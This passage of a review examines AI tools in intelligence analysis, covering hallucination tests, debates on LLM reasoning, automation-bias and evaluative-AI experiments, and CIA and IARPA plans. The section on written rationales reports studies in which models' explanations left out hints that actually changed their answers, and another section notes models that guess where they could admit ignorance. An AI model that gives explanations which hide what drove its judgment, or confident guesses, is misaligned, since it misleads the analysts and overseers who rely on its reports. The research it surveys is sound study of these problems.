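| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | November | 59% |

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the version of the test that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the September figures are not strictly comparable with later ones. The effort setting also matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at medium effort was 4%. Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort gave the most correct answers, 79%, but its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, more than half of those it did not get right.

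Developers and independent testers can report very different hallucination rates for the same model. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's published rate from 4.2% to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51% that month. OpenAI's rate and Artificial Analysis's can't be measures of the same thing, so an agency choosing a model should ask what each one is a percentage of.

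In the test, models answer from memory, whereas an analyst would normally give them documents. The rates therefore don't measure how often a model would misreport a cable it had just read. They are more relevant to questions the documents don't answer. Suppose the Ostrel analyst asks whether the army has brought up ammunition, and no report mentions it. The useful answer is that nobody knows, because she can then ask for a satellite image. A model that usually guesses may tell her instead that the ammunition has arrived.

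### Whether the machines are reasoning at all

Some philosophers think the results above show only an imitation of reasoning. Inferring a cause from its effects is called abduction, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) that language models don't do this, although their output looks as if they did. A model learns the probabilities of the next word from its training text and writes by repeatedly sampling from them. They say it produces explanations because the people who wrote that text explain things, and that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

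Floridi and colleagues distinguish two stages of inquiry, thinking of a hypothesis and then testing it. They accept that models can supply candidate hypotheses, but say that a model by itself has no way to check them against the world.

The astrology example is weaker than it looks, because a person who had read only astrology would give the same answers, though she might be reasoning very well from bad evidence. Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds are also a problem for the argument. No text that the models learned from could have contained Dagny Hollman's laboratory, so an agent that finds it must be using the documents. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the model has learned the general pattern of following a trail and fills in new names, but then it is hard to say how a well-learned pattern of inference differs from inference. The disagreement is about whether describing the mechanism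 as next-word prediction settles what the whole system is doing. Floridi and colleagues grant elsewhere in the paper that whether a process counts as random can depend on the level at which it is described.

The practical part of Floridi and colleagues' argument holds up better. HypoArena's judges often preferred the best models' hypotheses to the experts' own, while Opus 5's probabilities in the biology test were no better than a constant 50%. Models were good at generating hypotheses and poor at weighing them, much as Floridi and colleagues would expect. But training on known outcomes considerably improved how models weighed hypotheses, and an agent that can search can look for evidence against its own answer. This suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from how developers train and equip the models, rather than from what the models are.

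### Whether a written rationale shows what drove the judgment

Most models can write out their reasons, but this provides the audit trail that structured techniques are meant to create only if those reasons produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons related to the subject of the question. Those models were much older, but researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that newer ones, built to reason at length before answering, also often left out a hint that had changed their answer.

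Two results from Igoe and colleagues bear on whether their models' written reasoning showed how the models reached their judgments, though the study did not test this. Writing out the reasoning slightly reduced the preference for early evidence, so the text had some effect on the judgment. But after training, the version that gave a probability immediately did marginally better than the version that reasoned first. Since the models could judge well without writing out reasons, a reader can't assume that the written reasons explain the judgments.

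People's written reasoning can mislead too, as some analysts' ACH matrices did in the tribe experiment, but anyone can check a machine's by changing the evidence and running it again. Suppose that a model puts the probability of an Ostrelian attack at 67% and writes that the informant's report was decisive. The analyst can delete the report and ask again, in a fresh session so the first answer has no influence. If the model now gives 33%, its explanation was probably right. If the figure stays at 67%, something else produced it, and she should delete the other reports one at a time to find out what. Deleting any single report may change little, because two of them support the same conclusion and either is enough. She would then have to delete them in pairs, which for thirty reports means 435 more runs.

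## Experiments and agency reports on analysts who use automated tools

Agencies plan to use machines to help analysts, who will still have to decide when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with members of the public and tasks that take a minute or less. Almost all the publicly available evidence about analysts using such tools on real intelligence comes from officials' speeches and plans.

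### Programs that organise the evidence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US intelligence agencies' research office paid for work on analysts' tools at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), the Xerox offshoot where Pirolli and Card worked. Stefik, who ran the laboratory and had co-written the laser printer study, recalls that the laboratory built several prototypes with analysts' help and ran experiments between 2002 and 2008, but he gives no results from the experiments.

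One product was a small program for ACH that PARC designed with Heuer. It adds up the inconsistency scores and can sort the evidence by diagnosticity. It thus keeps more in view than an analyst can remember and directs her attention to diagnostic evidence, which are two of the aims on Pirolli and Card's list. But the quality of the sorting depends on the list of hypotheses. If the Ostrel analyst has left out the bluff, the program may put the blood trucks near the top of the sorted evidence.

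Another PARC tool, City Lights, put marks along the edges of a window to show what lay outside it, so people could read one part of a large collection while keeping track of the rest. At Georgia Tech, John Stasko's group built Jigsaw, which picks out the people, places and organisations in a set of documents and shows which ones appear together. Analysts spend less time scanning each document, and follow-up searches are quick because they can click on a name to see where else it occurs.

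Stasko's group tested Jigsaw in 2009 with 16 people, who looked for a hidden threat in a set of fictional reports. Some used Jigsaw and the others used one of three more traditional methods. The results suggested that Jigsaw helped, but with only 16 people divided among four methods, the difference could have been due to chance.

Suggesting hypotheses was also on Pirolli and Card's list, but none of these programs did it. Later programs moved from arranging the analyst's material towards writing for her. *Co-Arg* (2018) traces George Mason University's Cogent back through a series of programs that began in 2005. Cogent turns the analyst's diagram of an argument into a structured report, which she then edits. BARD also drafts explanations of its networks, though Nicholson and colleagues had not tested whether these explanations improved anyone's answers.

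Large language models can do far more of the writing. In a 2025 tool called VIS-ReAct, the analyst moves items around a visual workspace, and a model infers her interests and revises a report to match. *Agentic Reasoning and Refinement through Semantic Interaction* (2025) compares it with a simpler version that revised the report directly from her moves. The simpler version sometimes added material that looked reasonable but had serious faults. VIS-ReAct displays its guess about her intentions next to each change, so she can see when the guess is wrong. The developers made this comparison themselves, by reading the reports.

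### Accepting and rejecting a machine's advice

Analysts who get advice from a program can accept bad advice, which researchers call automation bias, or reject good advice, which they call algorithm aversion. Both mistakes can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification.

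Kahn and colleagues tested both mistakes on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to her own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. She then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and they told her whether this adviser had been tested extensively or was still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and she could change her answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

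In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The cadets seemed no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust, because they seem to include rounds in which the person had already identified the aircraft correctly and the AI agreed. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person changed her answer to match it, so these rounds would have counted as rejections. They say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted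 the person. But the 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and an AI should have advised them in four out of nine of these, or about 1,560 rounds. The analysis covers 1,592, which is too many to include only contradictions.

The difference in automation bias is more reliable, but its cause is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, took part three years later, and got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. They suspect military training explains it but acknowledge they can't prove this. Consistent with this explanation, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been through extensive testing, while civilians almost completely ignored its testing.

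Anyone can check the shape of an aircraft's wing, but when people judge something they can't check, such as the intentions of Ostrel's president, they seem to go by how sure they already are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases, from only 27 people, in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. People with the lowest confidence in their own answer adopted the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but it also means that a new analyst, who has no view of her own yet, is the most likely to adopt the machine's.

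Analysts also need to know how strongly a machine's opinion should count as evidence. Suppose a model tells the Ostrel analyst that an attack is "more likely". She needs to know how often the model says this before attacks and how often before exercises. If the figures were 80% and 40%, she should double her odds of an attack, raising her probability from 33% to 50%, but nobody has given her those figures. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave people a verbal opinion on whether someone in a picture was over 21 (DGP stands for "data-generating process"). It concludes that people who get such advice from an opaque program may not treat it as a signal of known strength. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and they suggest trying calibrated probabilities next.

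### Thresholds and independent judgments

A machine's advice can change how people judge without making them less accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some people had no help. Others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without extra information, and these recommendations were right 70% of the time. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

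Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but people who saw recommendations became more willing to say yes. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart) from threshold (how much evidence the person wants before saying yes). The threshold fell most, by 0.34 units, when recommendations came with explanations.

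Suppose someone has a sensitivity of 1 (an invented figure) and the study's baseline threshold of 1.16. She would spot 25 of every 100 themes that were present and wrongly accept 5 of every 100 that were absent. If her threshold fell by 0.34, she would spot 37 and wrongly accept 9. For the Ostrel analyst, a lower threshold would mean more warnings of attack, both true and false. An agency that fears surprise more than false alarms might want that, but it should make that choice itself instead of leaving it to whoever designed the screen.

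Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as prone to this as novices. Their participants were members of the public, some of whom knew more about such puzzles than others, so the result is weak evidence about professionals who have spent years on one subject.

Agencies could avoid the shift by getting the human judgment before anyone sees the machine's. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested a simple version of this. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides.

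Taking the researchers' figures together, people given ordinary advice were about 5 percentage points more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right, and about 5 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the advice improved accuracy on average.

Separate judgments did better still, by 4.45 percentage points on average, and were ahead in all ten sets. The reason lies in the disagreements:

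| | AI right and person wrong | AI wrong and person right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Final answer right when the AI advised | 34% | 80% |
| Final answer right when a second person decided | 71% | 47% |

People who got advice mostly stuck to their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second person had no first answer to defend. In every 100 cases, she would gain about eight right answers from disagreements where the AI was right and lose about four from those where it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, her advantage would vanish if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of disagreements.

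The main doubt about using Berger and colleagues' rule for intelligence is that nobody knows how often an AI would be right when it disagreed with an experienced analyst, and that a planted report could fool both the AI and the second analyst. The rule did worse than AI advice with explanations in 3 of 16 tests. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people scored 51%, barely better than guessing. The rule needs people who can judge the case themselves, and analysts are least able to do that when someone is deceiving them.

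The second person also adds work, since people and AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues calculated their results by pairing answers that people had already given, so they have not shown that a real office would keep the judgments separate.

### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Tim Miller, Benk's co-author, had proposed a different remedy, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The machine may help to rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend an answer. The user then picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. Miller drew on Klein's theory of frames.

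The Ostrel analyst might ask the program for the evidence on a bluff. It would list as evidence for a bluff that the army parked the blood trucks where satellites could see them, and as evidence against it that an informant reports orders to attack. She could then ask for the evidence on an attack. This is much like filling in an ACH matrix one column at a time, with the program proposing the entries. The program gives her no verdict to accept, but she can still choose to ask only about the hypothesis she favours.

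Three trials have tested forms of the idea. In the first, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 members of the public whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house. A program had learned from about 1,500 sales how strongly each fact pointed to each price, measured on a logarithmic scale like the Ostrel analyst's log odds. One group saw the program's recommendation and the evidence for it, a second saw that evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices without a recommendation.

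| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence on every price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the program's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

People who saw evidence on every price copied fewer of the program's mistakes but also missed a few more of its right answers. They took no longer and gave better probabilities. However, Le and colleagues had picked the houses so that the program was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on every price kept people from copying the program's mistake in about 21 of every 100 houses it got wrong, but made them miss its right answer in about 7 of every 100 it got right. These effects would have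 cancelled out if the program had been right about three-quarters of the time. The real balance is somewhat worse for evidence on every price, because some people who avoided the program's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

The design also did not protect against misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price when the true price was high, and every participant in the evidence group whose explanations the researchers read chose medium. An analyst facing a competent deceiver has the same problem.

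Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evaluative AI group had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against. Other groups automatically saw the evidence, a recommendation, or both.

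| Help | Brier score | Seconds per case | Personal facts mentioned afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.200 | 41 | 3.1 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 1.9 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 | 1.6 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, since each person judged only four cases. The last column is more worrying because, when Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those with any kind of AI help mentioned far fewer facts about the strangers than those without it. They may have left some of the thinking to the machine, even when it recommended nothing, or they may just have described the machine's part instead of their own.

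Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened both kinds of evidence every time. Le's participants saw some evidence without asking for it, which may be why they used it more. A busy analyst may not look at the case against her view if she has to click to see it.

The third trial, Benk and Miller's, used word puzzles. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation was no more accurate than the others, and took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation. Its threshold for saying yes was not detectably different from that of people with no help. This is a point in favour of the design, but the gap between this group and the recommendation group was small compared with the margin of error. Miller was a co-author of two of the three trials, including the only one that found a gain in accuracy, so more tests by people with no stake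 in the idea would be useful.

None of these experiments measured whether people who use AI think of fewer hypotheses. The researchers supplied the possible answers: friend or enemy; low, medium or high; theme or no theme. A trial would have to let people list their own hypotheses to show whether a machine makes them more or less likely to leave out a possibility such as the bluff.

Showing sources may also help. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers to questions when it listed its sources. The paper's own fact-checking experiment did not show how credible each source was, because credibility varies and people judge it differently. An intelligence analyst needs that information. If a machine gave her evidence for and against an attack without saying that half of it came from one doubtful informant, she would be in the same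 position as the Iraq analysts who read Curveball's reports without knowing of the doubts about him.

### Planning studies and REASON

The US Air Force asked RAND what it would need for sensemaking over the next decade. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how the Air Force combines several kinds of intelligence to find and follow targets. The researchers mapped the process, identified its biggest problems, considered which kinds of AI might help with each, and examined the risks of a hypothetical system. RAND suggests that any organisation that does sensemaking could use this approach.

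They conclude that people must build good data sets and label them properly before an AI can learn from them, and that analysts can predict many of an AI's mistakes if they know the limits of its training data. They still consider older "expert systems", which apply rules written by people, useful. Warren and colleagues recommend starting with tools that fit the way analysts already work, since staff are tired of learning new ones, and they want the Air Force to plan for the loss of skills that may follow. All of this is expert judgment. Learning an AI's weaknesses could plausibly help, but people in Berger and colleagues' data were poor at telling good advice from bad, and RAND's study did not measure whether training would change that.

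IARPA has gone further and paid for a tool through its Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online programme, introduced in *REASON Proposers' Day* (2022). The software comments on an analyst's draft. IARPA's *REASON* describes how it would point her to important evidence she has not considered and help her work out which of the rival explanations has the strongest support. According to HSToday, the call for proposals defined weak reasoning as reasoning that fails to support the judgment or contains logical flaws.

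Suppose the Ostrel analyst writes that an attack is likely because of the blood trucks and the informant. The software might find a cable from last year that mentions blood trucks at the annual exercise, and comment that the trucks do not distinguish an attack from an exercise. Such a search would have helped the analysts who studied the Ariane 5 explosion. Because the comment comes after she has formed her own view, it also avoids some of the problems with advice that comes first. She might not act on it, though, since people in Berger and colleagues' data often kept a wrong first answer.

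Steven Rieber, who manages the IARPA programme, says in SC Magazine's *Novel AI for better intel reports under development at IARPA* that busy analysts often lack the time for structured methods, and that the software would give its comments at the push of a button. Coulthart's survey suggests that saving time may not be enough to make analysts use the software.

IARPA does not appear to have published any evaluation of REASON. A good evaluation would need analysts who stay to the end, random assignment to the software, and questions whose answers become known, all of which IARPA's earlier programme CREATE lacked. IARPA's stated aim for REASON is better evidence and reasoning in reports. The tests of SWARM also measured reasoning, and did not establish whether the conclusions were more often right.

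### What the CIA says it is doing

American agencies were experimenting with machine-written intelligence reports before chatbots became popular. According to Breaking Defense, the Director of National Intelligence once held a public contest for programs that could imitate analysts' reports. The winning entry, by a French programmer, looked good but made little sense. The director's office still called the results "highly encouraging".

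By 2024 agencies were using AI for narrower jobs. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) reports that the FBI used it to prioritise tips and that the CIA's open-source branch had built a chatbot for analysts. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, an opinion article, names the CIA's system as OSIRIS and says it summarises large amounts of public material. Its author thinks rigorous analysis will be harder to speed up than processing images or intercepted signals, where data are plentiful and results easier to measure.

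Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest public account of the agency's plans on 9 April 2026. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports his main points:

- The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.
- It had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.
- AI "co-workers" inside its analysis software will draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and flag trends.
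- Within ten years, officers will manage teams of AI agents.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the co-workers should be in all of the agency's analysis software within two years. It also says the CIA produced the first report with no human involvement. Defense One reported only that AI had generated it, and *CIA moves to embed AI across intelligence workflows* calls it both "autonomous" and "generated with AI assistance". None of the three states the report's subject or length, who checked it, or whether its judgments were right. The number of projects isn't very informative either, since a translation tool and a system for forecasting coups would each count as one.

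Ellis promised that the co-workers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but key judgments are the conclusions of a report. If a program drafts them before the analyst writes her own, she is in the same position as the people in Benk and Miller's experiment who saw a recommendation first. She would stay more independent if she wrote her judgments first and the program then compared them with the evidence.

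Using a program to check drafts against the standards looks safer, because the analyst has already done her work. But it is hard to tell when the program is right, because even trained graders agreed only moderately with each other. A program could apply the standards the same way every time and still be wrong. The CIA could test it on old reports that several people had graded separately, and publish how often its grades matched theirs.

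The agency may also have to change models at short notice. Ellis said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and wants to buy from several. Earlier in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Buying from several companies protects the agency from such disputes. But Xiao and Yu found that models go wrong in different ways, so an analyst who has learned one model's weaknesses would have to learn another's.

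CIA director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency can't wait for a "risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). To notice its mistakes and correct them, the CIA would need to record which judgments a machine had drafted and compare them with events.

### The argument over analysts' skills

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published much of the debate about how AI will affect analysts. Its articles give their writers' opinions, not the agency's position. *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, March 2024) described agencies as mainly using rudimentary machine learning to sort sensor data and spot oddities in images. Brown noted that intelligence officers were hotly debating how quickly to adopt generative AI, with more at stake than in other fields.

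Others want to rebuild the whole process. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes that teams of people and machines collect, analyze and deliver intelligence all at once, rather than in sequence as in the traditional "intelligence cycle". Kang and Stasko's student teams already worked much like this. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article of September 2026, the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier describes six forms of a new kind of tradecraft and the investments they would need. He warns that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

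Critics inside the intelligence world worry about an earlier step, the framing of the question. An analyst can check a summary against the documents, but it is harder to notice a possibility that nobody mentioned. Suppose the Ostrel analyst asks a model why two brigades have moved, and it suggests an attack, an exercise and a bluff. All three are sensible, and she weighs them carefully, but the real reason is that Ostrel's president distrusts the brigades' commander and wants him far from the capital. Without the model, she might have thought of this, or she might have had only one idea and done worse than the model.

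The critics add that if every analyst asks the same model, colleagues who seem to agree independently may all be repeating its answer, which is a form of circular reporting. Using several models would help only if they don't share the same tendencies. Critics also want analysts to record which parts of a report a machine wrote and what they asked it, so that a reviewer can trace how an error got in.

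Supporters think AI could improve such records. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle*, another opinion article, points out that a finished report leaves out most of the analyst's work, including the rival hypotheses she considered and her doubts about sources. It argues that AI makes it practical to record every step and deliver a searchable log with the conclusions. The log's value would depend on its contents, because a reviewer can rely more on a program's exact record of which documents an agent opened than on the agent's own explanation of its judgment.

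In *AI and Expertise*, also from September 2026, a counterintelligence analyst writing as Martin describes intelligence as work that officials delegate. They can't watch a missile site or sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so they hand their "senses and sense-making" to an agency. On this view, an analyst who has a model do the reading is passing on a job that was entrusted to her. The minister who asks about Ostrel can question her about her judgment, and she needs to know the evidence well enough to answer.

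Her ability to do this may fade if she stops practising. Junior analysts learn by sorting reports, drafting, and having a senior colleague tell them what they missed, and the CIA wants its co-workers to help with these tasks. Warren and colleagues recommend practice data sets to maintain analysts' skills. Nobody seems to have measured the loss of skill among analysts, but there is some evidence from medicine. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others of Polish doctors who search the colon for growths that may turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before their clinics started using AI and in 22% afterwards. The two groups of patients may have differed, so the fall may not be due to lost skill alone.

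An agency could check for the same effect by having analysts work some cases without the machine each month and scoring their forecasts. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* predicted that AI would free analysts' time for harder thinking, and analysts could spend some of that time on these cases.
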